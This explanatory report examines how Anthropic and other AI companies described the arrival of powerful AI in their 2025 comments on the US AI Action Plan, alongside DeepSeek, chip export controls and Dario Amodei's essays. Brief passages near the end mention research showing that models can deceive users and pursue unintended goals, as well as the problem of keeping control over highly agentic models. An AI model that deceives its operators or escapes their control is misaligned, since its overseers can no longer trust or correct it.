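# How AI companies told Washington that powerful AI was a few years away: comment letters and chief-executive essays since 2025

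## The White House request for comments and the DeepSeek release

In early 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that unsettled Washington and Wall Street, the US government asked the public what to include in the AI Action Plan, the national strategy for artificial intelligence it was writing. Several frontier labs responded. These are companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some told the government how soon they expected AI to rival human ability, and added requests about chips, electricity, copyright and state law. Their chief executives made similar arguments in essays and newspaper articles. Critics have interpreted the forecasts as lobbying.

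### The order and the request

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The order gave a small group of officials 180 days, until late July, to produce an action plan. The president's science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser were to lead the work. The same officials had to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and identify anything that conflicted with the new policy.

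The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) followed on 6 February, issued on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Government bodies use such notices to collect public comment before they write a policy. Anyone could reply, including companies, academics, state and tribal governments and private individuals. Each could send one response of up to 15 pages by 15 March. The notice listed some twenty possible topics, including chips, data centres, energy, intellectual property and export controls, and encouraged respondents to propose "concrete AI policy actions".

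A request like this commits the government to very little. The notice stated that replies were not offers that could lead to a contract, that respondents would bear their own costs, and that officials would take the comments "into consideration". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, told prospective commenters in its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that they were entitled to a "reasoned response", but the notice does not promise one.

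The notice described the revoked Biden order as having "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate in AI" and said the new plan should keep burdensome requirements away from private companies. Companies drafting letters therefore knew which arguments their readers would welcome. Where a letter dwells on American leadership or the cost of regulation, the notice probably prompted some of that emphasis. But its list of topics did not include when AI of any given ability would arrive, so the companies that offered a date volunteered it.

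The privacy professionals' association IAPP (2025) reported that the government had received more than 8,700 responses by 18 March, none of them yet public. The law firm Mintz put the number at 8,755 in *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025). In April the White House released what it described as over 10,000 comments. NITRD, the federal coordination office that collected them, lists 10,068, about 1,300 more than Mintz's figure, even though it had by then removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions. NITRD does not explain the increase. Several companies had published their own letters in March, before the official release.

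Fair use and preemption recur in those letters. Fair use is the US copyright doctrine that AI companies rely on to train models on protected works without a licence. Large technology companies defended it, while a group of Hollywood actors, directors and writers opposed it. Preemption means federal law overriding state law. It mattered to the companies because, as IAPP noted, a widely cited tracker showed nearly 800 AI-related bills that year. According to Mintz, an organisation of state legislators defended the states' own AI laws.

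### What DeepSeek released

In December 2024 DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, released a language model called V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading American models of the time. V3 drew attention for its reported training cost of $5.576 million, which DeepSeek calculated from 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

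That figure covers only the training of the released model and, according to the report, excludes earlier research and test runs. It is also based on an assumed rental price for the chips, not on what DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s cost to buy.

Within those limits, the reported figure of 2.8 million hours is fairly credible. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 30.84 million hours on better chips, about eleven times as many, for comparable or worse performance. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated about 2.5 million hours from V3's size and training data, using standard formulas that relate a model's scale to the computing it needs. Part of the saving came from V3's "mixture of experts" design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) for any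 one piece of text. DeepSeek had engineered the model well, but its results were still consistent with the known relation between computing and performance.

On 20 January 2025, the day of the inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through many intermediate steps before it answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* how they built it on V3. For the first version, they gave the base model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it only when the final answer was right. During training, its average score on a well-known American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For the published R1, they added further rounds of training to make the output readable and more useful outside mathematics and code.

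DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed on par with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and released R1 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, including commercially. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with $60 for o1 according to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*.

### Why investors and officials were alarmed

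A week later, on Monday 27 January, investors sold AI stocks after DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, fell just under 17%, wiping out $593 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. An index of semiconductor companies dropped 9.2%.

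Investors had been betting that better AI would require ever more chips, power plants and data centres. Only days earlier, Trump had announced Stargate, a private plan to spend a stated $500 billion on such infrastructure. If a Chinese company could match the leaders for under $6 million, much of that spending looked unnecessary. Nusca (2025), in *DeepSeek*, a Fortune newsletter, put the sum at 3% to 5% of what OpenAI had reportedly spent to develop o1. That comparison overstates DeepSeek's cost advantage, because it sets the rental cost of one training run for V3 against an outside estimate of the whole development of a different kind of model. In the same newsletter, Jeremy Kahn argued that cheaper AI might even raise demand for chips because companies would find many more uses for it, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

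Officials had a separate worry, because American policy had assumed that holding back chips would hold back Chinese AI, and a Chinese company had now released a strong model. Meyer (2025), also in Fortune, wrote that the administration appeared to have been as surprised as investors. According to The Hill's *Trump: DeepSeek ‘wake-up call’ for US tech giants*, Trump called the release "a wake-up call for our industries" but also told House Republicans that cheaper methods could be a positive development. Mintz's *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (2025) reported that lawmakers and companies called for tighter limits on chip exports.

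The release supported two seemingly opposite readings of that policy. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that even very effective chip controls cannot completely stop progress in the countries they target, since better methods make up part of the difference. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued instead in *The H20 Problem* that DeepSeek had trained on American chips it could buy legally because the government had been slow to restrict them. DeepSeek's chief executive had said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. It seems to us that the two readings are compatible, and that the dispute is over how much the controls can delay progress and whether that delay is worth the drawbacks.

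### Chips, export controls and the Diffusion Rule

Export controls are US rules, run by the Commerce Department, that restrict the sale abroad of advanced chips, chip-making tools or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia worked around successive rules by offering new chips. In October 2022 the department restricted Nvidia's best AI chips, including the H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, which fell below the limit because it had slower connections between chips. DeepSeek used the H800 for V3. In October 2023 the department restricted the H800 too, and Nvidia announced the H20.

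The H20 is weaker at some tasks than others. The H100 can be roughly 3.3 to 6.7 times faster in the number formats that AI uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, and that gap matters most for training. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, depends more on how quickly memory can supply the chip with data, and IFP puts the H20 20% ahead of the H100 at this task. The think tank wanted H20 sales stopped and had reason to stress the point, but the Congressional Research Service also describes the chip as optimised for inference. Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 require a lot of inference, so the H20 was becoming more valuable as the companies were writing their letters, and Chinese firms could still buy it throughout the comment period.

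The Biden administration released the Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, largely to stop China from obtaining chips or computing power through third countries. The rule sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18 close allies and partners, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Essentially unrestricted |
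| Two | Most of the world, including India | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or double that with a government agreement; more for approved operators |
| Three | China, Russia, North Korea and other adversaries | Effectively none |

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count against a country's cap. Large American cloud companies could build widely in tier-two countries if they met security standards, but they had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one of those countries.

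Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) judged some of the industry's opposition self-serving, since the rule limited what these companies could sell, but took seriously their argument that tier-two buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration had left the rule in place when the comment period closed, so companies could still hope to change it through their letters.

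Electricity is the other physical limit. The companies measure their largest data centres in gigawatts. One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027.

### What counts as a forecast, and where it appears

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Companies define it differently, and some uses come with no definition. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, for example, opens by saying that language models are closing the gap to AGI but doesn't define the term. Anthropic prefers "powerful AI" and gives its own description of it. A timeline claim, which is a statement about when AI of a given ability will exist, is easier to check if it names a year and describes the ability. Without either, a claim that AGI is near is almost impossible to prove wrong.

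A comment letter speaks for the company, and its first readers are the officials writing the policy. The National Science Foundation notice required each letter to name whoever filed it and to state that its contents were approved for public release and free of confidential business information. Someone at the company therefore had to clear the text, and at a large company lawyers probably reviewed it too.

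A chief executive publishes a personal essay under their own name, usually on a personal or company website. It can be any length and addresses employees, investors, rivals and the public as well as officials. Lawyers may review it before publication, but readers usually cannot tell. A newspaper op-ed is shorter, needs the editors' approval, and is written for a broad political and business readership. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote one for the Wall Street Journal with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The Carnegie Endowment cites it as an example of support for the Diffusion Rule's approach. An op-ed with an outside co-author is weaker evidence of a company's official position than a letter the company filed itself.

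These differences allow an imperfect test of sincerity. An executive who gives officials, investors and the public the same date may still be wrong, or may be repeating a useful line, but a date that changes with the audience would be harder to explain innocently. The questions are therefore what each company claimed about timing, and whether its commercial interest in revenue, investment, contracts, lighter rules or weaker competitors shaped the claim.

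## Anthropic's letter: powerful AI by 2027 and what it asked for

Anthropic filed its ten-page comment letter on 6 March 2025, nine days before the deadline. The company told the White House that powerful AI would arrive within the president's term and that the government should start preparing at once (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, described itself as one of the ten most valuable private companies in the United States. It had released a new version of Claude, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February.

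Anthropic argued that AI systems able to do the work of leading scientists may be close. It said they will bring great economic and military advantages but could also help someone build a biological weapon. It therefore asked the government to develop its own means of testing them, keep advanced chips from China, help AI companies guard against theft, and make sure there is enough electricity to do the work in America. It also asked federal agencies to adopt AI and statisticians to start measuring its effect on jobs.

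### The definition of powerful AI

Amodei dislikes the term AGI. The letter defines Anthropic's alternative, "powerful AI", by four properties:

- They match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
- They can use everything a person doing digital work can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
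- They can reason through complex tasks on their own for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a very capable employee would.
- They can act on the physical world through digital connections to laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools.

The company summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The list and the phrase come from *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay on the possible benefits of AI, which gave six properties. Anthropic left two of them out of the letter. One was that the computers used to train the model could then run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The other was that the copies could work separately or collaborate as people do. Without those two properties, the definition describes one gifted scientist rather than the large number that "country" implies.

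The essay also set a higher standard for the properties that the letter kept. Amodei described a system smarter than a Nobel laureate, able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels, and better at computer work than the most capable people in the world. An official who read only the letter could reasonably conclude that a single system equal to a laureate would count as powerful AI.

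That gap matters for checking the forecast. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an analysis from the AI safety group Redwood Research, turns the essay's fuller description into a test. Under that test, the forecast fails if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot do any of three things: run AI research with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote scientific work of a given company in most fields, or do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. These criteria are Redwood's inferences, and Anthropic has not adopted them. Someone using the letter's four properties instead could judge the forecast correct much sooner.

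### "Could", "expect" and "will"

Anthropic wrote cautiously in its letter that, on "current research trajectories", powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It did not describe the trajectories and referred readers to *Machines of Loving Grace* for a fuller treatment, but that essay has very little on timing. Amodei wrote there that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and that there were also "ways it could take much longer". He then set the question aside and assumed for the rest of the essay that powerful AI would come reasonably soon.

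Anthropic published a summary on its website the same day with a firmer prediction: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this to Amodei's essay, which contains no such statement. Redwood Research noticed the discrepancy and called the web post substantially stronger than either the essay or the letter.

The three verbs make different forecasts. "Could emerge as soon as" gives an earliest plausible date. A person who puts the chance at one in five can write it honestly, and if 2027 ends without powerful AI the sentence will still not have been false. "We expect" ordinarily means that something is more likely than not. The web post also narrowed the window, from the whole of 2027 to its first months, so it will have missed if nothing of the kind exists by the middle of that year. (A single miss would not prove much, since a forecaster who gives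 something a 55% chance should be wrong nearly half the time.)

Anthropic used "will", the word closest to certainty, for a later deadline. It opened the letter by stating that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029, and repeated the point in its conclusion, prefaced by "we believe". Redwood suggests that this implies a probability of perhaps 80%. The letter's two forecasts are consistent because, as Redwood also points out, someone this confident about 2029 could still put the chance by early 2027 at only about 25%.

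Amodei and Anthropic have been more guarded elsewhere. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports a Bloomberg interview in which Amodei called 2026 the earliest date for powerful AI, but not necessarily the most likely one. He could imagine obstacles delaying it for a hundred years, but would bet on it arriving this decade. In a February 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic gave the date as "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be "considerably further out".

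| Date | Where | When powerful AI might come | Allowance for a later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | As early as 2026 | Could take much longer |
| November 2024 | Bloomberg interview | 2026 at the earliest | Probably this decade; a century is possible |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | Possibly 2026 or 2027 | Almost certainly by 2030 |
| March 2025 | Comment letter | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 | "Will" arrive by January 2029 |
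| March 2025 | Web post | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027 | None |
| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Perhaps in one to two years | Could be considerably further out |

The earliest date Anthropic gave for powerful AI barely changes across these texts, but its confidence and the latest date do. In the less than a month between the Paris statement and the letter, the date by which Anthropic was nearly sure powerful AI would arrive became at least a year earlier. The company had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a programming tool, Claude Code, in the meantime, and the web post cites both as further evidence that powerful AI would come soon. But the audience is probably a simpler explanation, since officials are more likely to act on something that will happen while they are in office.

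The hedges mostly disappeared when others repeated the forecast. In *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, a news report for Semafor, Jones (2025) wrote that Amodei "expects" such systems to reach consumers as early as the following year, though neither the letter nor the post mentions a release to consumers. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #50* that Anthropic believed powerful AI "will emerge in 2026 or 2027".

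### Government testing and the bioweapons evidence

Anthropic put testing first among its requests. It wanted the government to be able to quickly assess any powerful AI system, foreign or domestic, for its national security uses and dangers. Anthropic asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that had signed testing agreements with several AI companies. It also proposed that NIST, the department's standards agency, develop tests with the intelligence and defence agencies. This work would require classified computing facilities and a team that understood both AI and national security.

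In the letter, Anthropic also argued that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, the law should require developers like itself to test for them. It said the government first needed the capacity to gather that evidence. Jones observed that testing would change little for Anthropic, which had already volunteered an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for government tests in the United States and Britain.

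As evidence of the danger, the company reported "concerning improvements" in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development. The system card, the technical report that Anthropic published with the model, describes two controlled trials in which participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use the model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

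Participants from an outside company scored 24% on average without the model and 50% with it. Anthropic's own employees scored 27% and 57%. The model thus raised scores by a factor of about 2.1. In its analysis, Anthropic treated a factor of up to 2.8 as an acceptable risk and a factor of 5 as a significant one. Nobody in either group produced a convincing plan without critical errors, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well in this trial as the model before it. It did better than that model on automated tests of biological knowledge, and some experts who questioned it at length also judged it to be better.

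Anthropic concluded that the model was still "sufficiently far away" from the threshold for its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, which apply once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. It also saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need those safeguards. In its letter, Anthropic reported the improvement but not the finding that the model was still below the threshold, so officials got a more alarming picture of the existing model than the trials supported.

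However, Anthropic's argument depended on the trend, which continued. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give such help. It called this a precaution. The company again made the judgement itself, which is some reason to want the government testers the letter asked for.

The second piece of evidence was DeepSeek's R1, which in Anthropic's early tests answered most questions about turning biology into weapons, even when the person asking had plainly malicious intent. Anthropic conceded that R1 itself lacked capabilities that mattered for national security, but it worried about what would happen if a much more capable model with equally weak safeguards were released for anyone to download.

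### Chips and stolen models

Anthropic asked for four specific changes to export controls, including a restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip. It conceded that the H20 is weak at initial training but argued that the chip's strength in generating text now matters for training too. Reasoning models such as R1 learn by writing out many attempted solutions, so a chip that generates text quickly also speeds up that stage of training.

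The next two requests concerned chip smuggling through third countries. A country at high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with the US government before it could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The agreement would require it to align its export controls with American ones, take security measures against smuggling to China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

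Anthropic also wanted to lower the Diffusion Rule's limit for orders without a licence, because it allowed a buyer to import up to 1,700 H100s, worth some $40 million. Thirty buyers who each stayed just under the limit could together import about as many chips as a tier-two country's whole basic cap allowed. Anthropic left the new figure to the government's End-User Review Committee. It also recommended restricting exports of "certain model weights", without specifying which. Its last request was more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls.

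These positions set Anthropic apart from much of the industry. Jones contrasted them with those of Nvidia and Microsoft, which had argued a week earlier that the Diffusion Rule went too far. Jones also reported that Anthropic had not cited the rule. The web post does not, but the letter cites the rule and builds on it. Anthropic buys computing power and does not sell chips, so tighter export controls cost it less than they cost Nvidia. Amodei had argued for tighter controls in January, in an essay on DeepSeek.

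Anthropic told the administration that chip restrictions had "effectively constrained" rival states from achieving significant advances in AI. That is hard to accept as written. The restrictions may well have slowed DeepSeek down, but six weeks before the letter it had released R1, a model on a par with OpenAI's o1 and a significant advance by most standards.

The chip controls depend partly on laboratory security, because a thief who copies a finished model gets the product of all the computing power that went into it. A single theft could undo much of what the controls achieve. Anthropic asked for classified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for industry staff, and new NIST standards for the computing clusters that train and run models. It also proposed that the government use its purchasing requirements to reward companies with better security.

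### Where the 50 gigawatts came from

Anthropic expected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take a computing cluster drawing about five gigawatts. It asked the government to set a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by that year, speed up permits and transmission lines, and open federal land to power plants and data centres. Anthropic warned that American developers might otherwise have to move abroad, where authoritarian governments were already offering cheap energy.

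Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a report from July, explains how the five-gigawatt figure leads to the 50-gigawatt one, which the letter doesn't do. The report assumes that a handful of American companies will each need a five-gigawatt site for their most advanced training runs, or 20 to 25 gigawatts together. It expects that running the finished models for customers will take at least as much again, bringing the total close to 50.

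The report compares this with outside forecasts for 2028. The research firm SemiAnalysis predicted 56 gigawatts for AI in the United States, excluding cooling. The RAND Corporation projected 117 gigawatts worldwide, and the United States accounts for almost half of the power that data centres use. Anthropic's total is therefore in line with other estimates, but such estimates change quickly. A leading 2023 forecast put the worldwide figure for 2028 at only 14 to 19 gigawatts.

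By July, Anthropic had pushed back its dates. It expected two-gigawatt training runs in 2027 and five-gigawatt runs in 2028, and it moved the 50 gigawatts to 2028. That figure was now a total for the sector, whereas the letter had asked for 50 gigawatts on top of existing capacity. In a 2026 post on electricity prices, Anthropic repeated the figure but said only that it would be needed "over the next several years".

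The original target was probably out of reach when Anthropic proposed it. According to the July report, a gigawatt-scale data centre can take up to two years to build, so a site needs its approvals by 2026 to run by 2028. By the same reasoning, a site for 2027 needed them in 2025, the year of the letter. New power plants also typically wait four to six years for a grid connection. The forecast for powerful AI did not slip with the power figures. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark stood by a similar forecast in September 2025.

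### Federal purchasing and economic data

Anthropic proposed that the administration identify "every instance" in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to that work. In effect, every government worker would get an AI assistant. Anthropic suggested starting with large civilian programmes, such as tax processing and the backlogs at the Social Security Administration. It asked the White House to put substantial AI purchases in the president's budget, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to use their existing powers to buy faster. Anthropic stood to gain directly, since it sells such assistants and already had government agencies as customers.

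Anthropic's economic requests would cost less than its others and benefit the company less. It expected more visible, large-scale economic effects to begin in 2025. It wanted the Census Bureau to add questions on AI to its surveys of how Americans spend their time and how businesses operate, and the White House to track how investment in computing power related to economic growth. It also asked officials to work with Congress to study how AI might change what the government can tax, which could matter a great deal if income shifts from wages to the owners of AI systems.

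### What the letter left out

Anthropic's letter omits two common industry requests that OpenAI and Google both made. One was for the government to treat training on copyrighted works as fair use, while the Center for AI Safety noted that Anthropic did not address copyright. The other was for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models.

Anthropic said almost as little in the letter about the danger that people might lose control of AI systems. In its Paris statement three weeks earlier, it had listed the "autonomous risks of powerful AI" alongside misuse, pointed to expert warnings about "loss of control", and cited its own research showing that models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals. The letter comes closest to the subject in one item near the end of the security section, which proposes a study of what might be needed "to ensure sufficient control over and security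 of highly agentic models", meaning models that act largely on their own.

Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* said that the word "safety" appears in Anthropic's letter only in connection with the AI Safety Institute, though it also occurs in the title of a report in a footnote. Platformer said Anthropic presented AI risks as questions of national security because the administration had rejected the language of safety, and compared this to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. Vice President Vance had told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The Center for AI Safety similarly advised readers to treat all the companies' letters as political documents written for their audience.

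Some people who share Anthropic's concerns thought it had conceded too much. One reader, commenting on a copy of Anthropic's post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the recommendations were all about misuse and beating China, when AI could also go wrong by accident. In *OpenAI #11*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disliked how far Anthropic had pushed existential risk aside, but thought the proposals had many thoughtful details as a "least you can do" agenda.

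The omission matters because tests for bioweapons knowledge would not necessarily reveal a model that deceives its operators, and an official who read only the letter would have little reason to ask for tests that would. Anthropic also softened its position on disclosure. It had called on governments in Paris to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans, but in Washington it asked the administration to find ways to "encourage" companies to share more about how they develop, test and secure their models.

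## Dario Amodei's essays on chips, China and regulation

In its March 2025 requests on chips, Anthropic repeated arguments Dario Amodei had made twice in January, first in the Wall Street Journal and then on his own website. He has written about AI policy regularly since. His request to keep advanced chips from China hardly changed over the next two years, but he asked for stronger measures on regulation. In 2025 he wanted companies to disclose their safety practices. By June 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block a model's release, and that September he called on the whole industry to slow down.

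### The Wall Street Journal op-ed

Amodei and Pottinger (2025), in *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage*, addressed the incoming administration on 6 January, two weeks before the inauguration and a week before the Diffusion Rule came out. They predicted that by 2027 the best AI "will likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners" in most of the sciences and in engineering. It would complete tasks that now take people months or years, including designing weapons and searching for cures. Anthropic's letter two months later was more cautious, using "could" rather than "likely". Amodei and Pottinger did not explain how they chose the date or mention that it might prove too early.

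Their main request was for conditions on chip exports to countries that China might use to get round American export controls. Data centres there would get American chips only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help Chinese AI. They also wanted the government to track exports of AI hardware and keep the largest data centres in the United States and its closest partners. The Diffusion Rule did much of this a week later. They also wanted officials to assess AI systems for national security threats and to use AI in government, and they welcomed Trump's campaign promises on energy and regulation. Their essay already outlined most of what Anthropic proposed in its March letter.

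Amodei and Pottinger argued that gains in AI compound, so whoever advanced most "during the next four years" would be much stronger for decades. As evidence that chip export controls worked, they cited the head of a leading Chinese AI company, who had called the embargo his main obstacle. DeepSeek, whose chief executive had said much the same, released R1 two weeks after the essay was published.

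### Why Amodei thought DeepSeek's costs were normal

Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* on 29 January, two days after Nvidia's shares fell, in reply to the many people who took R1 as evidence that the controls had failed. He argued that DeepSeek had trained its models cheaply because training gets cheaper for everyone each year, and that this made the controls more important. He based the argument on three facts about how AI develops.

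Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document the scaling laws, when they worked at OpenAI. These laws hold that, if nothing else changes, training a model with more computing power makes it steadily better at a wide range of tasks. In his hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%.

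Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing, which shifts the whole curve. If an idea doubles efficiency, a company can reach 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei said companies do not keep the savings, because a more capable model is worth so much to them that they spend the same or more to train a better one. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of about 1.68 a year. In 2025 he guessed that the factor was "maybe" 4.

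Lastly, companies sometimes change what they scale up. Until 2023 they mostly trained models on ever more text from the internet. In 2024 they added a second stage of reward-based training, called reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used for R1. Companies were spending so little on this stage that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. So for a short time, any company with a good base model could make a good reasoning model cheaply. Amodei thought this explained R1, which he considered much less innovative than V3. He expected this period to end once companies were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on the second stage.

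His cost calculation concerns V3. If costs fall fourfold in a year, a model as good as the American models of a year earlier should cost a quarter as much to train. But V3 was somewhat worse than those models. Amodei put the gap at a factor of two, meaning that an American company could have matched V3 with half the computing it had actually used. That halves the expected cost again:

4 (a year of falling costs) × 2 (lower quality) = 8

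A training cost one-eighth that of the American models would therefore be normal. The actual saving depends on what an American model cost, and Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". DeepSeek reported $5.576 million for V3. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, well within the trend. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was 9 times cheaper, slightly ahead of the trend. V3 would match the trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million.

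The calculation also assumes that the models were a full year apart, although Amodei himself put the gap at seven to ten months. At a fourfold annual decline, costs would fall by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2 in that time, which reduces the expected saving to 4.5 to 6.3 times. V3 would then be on trend only if Sonnet cost less than about $25 million to $35 million. The result depends even more on the fourfold rate. With the 2020 figure of 1.68, the expected saving over a full year is 3.4 times, though that figure excluded improvements in hardware and engineering.

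Amodei offered one check on his guess that costs fall about fourfold a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, outscored it on almost all benchmarks and cost customers about a tenth as much, a price fall of a little over sixfold a year. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, because a company can also cut its profit margin, but the comparison suggests that fourfold was not too high. Meta, however, used about eleven times as many chip-hours for Llama 3.1 as DeepSeek used for V3, and Llama 3.1 was no better. That would put V3 clearly ahead of the trend, unless Meta was behind it.

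Amodei's claim that V3 was "on-trend at best" is therefore weaker than he made it sound. His larger point still holds, because even on the assumptions least favourable to him, DeepSeek was perhaps two or three times cheaper than the trend predicted, while much of the public discussion compared its $6 million with the billions that American companies spend in total. He noted that DeepSeek as a company reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, a group that includes the H100, H800 and H20. They would have cost about $1 billion, and he guessed that the big American companies had only two or three times as many.

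### From millions of chips to a "unipolar" world

The rest of the essay applies the cost curve to policy. Amodei wrote that making AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He said several American companies would "definitely" have the chips, but it was unclear whether China would.

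If China could get millions of chips, Amodei wrote, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, which he called a bipolar world. He thought this might not stay balanced, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and already had a larger industrial base. It might take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a time. In that unipolar world, they could use their AI to build better AI and perhaps make a temporary lead permanent. Amodei thought only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips from China, so he concluded that the controls mattered more than anything else in determining which world would result.

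The steps in this argument have very different kinds of support.

| Step | Status | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| More computing makes better models | Measured | Years of training runs |
| Training costs fall about fourfold a year | Estimated | An older measurement of 1.68, which Amodei adjusted upwards |
| AI smarter than almost everyone needs millions of chips | Assumed | No calculation |
| It will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 | Assumed | No calculation |
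| China cannot make enough chips itself | Estimated | Comparison of Huawei's chips with Nvidia's |
| China cannot smuggle enough chips | Estimated | The sums of money involved |
| China would pull ahead if both countries had powerful AI | Assumed | A general remark about industry and military focus |
| A temporary American lead could last | Assumed | The idea that AI will speed up AI research |

The scaling laws are well established, but they describe how scores on particular tests rise with computing power. They do not show what score would amount to being smarter than almost everyone, or how many chips that would take. Amodei's account of DeepSeek's costs is sound, but the step from those costs to a forecast about world power is therefore among the least supported in his argument. He was more careful about the last step, claiming only "the possibility" of a lasting lead.

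Amodei thought that a country could hide $1 billion of trade in smuggled chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion. If 50,000 chips cost $1 billion, a million would cost about $20 billion, and he thought that many might also be hard to move physically. He suspected that some of DeepSeek's chips were smuggled. The rest were H800s, probably acquired before the ban, and H20s, which he wanted the government to ban too. He read this mixture as a sign that the controls were working, since without them DeepSeek would have used only H100s.

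In an early January 2025 op-ed, Amodei and Pottinger cited a Chinese executive's complaint about the embargo as a sign that the controls were effective. Three weeks later Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had not been "substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies, which is hard to reconcile with the op-ed. Both claims can be true if the controls were only starting to take effect, and in a footnote he predicted that the gap would grow with the next generation of computing clusters. If so, DeepSeek's record up to January 2025 is little evidence for or against the controls, and the case for them depends on their later effects.

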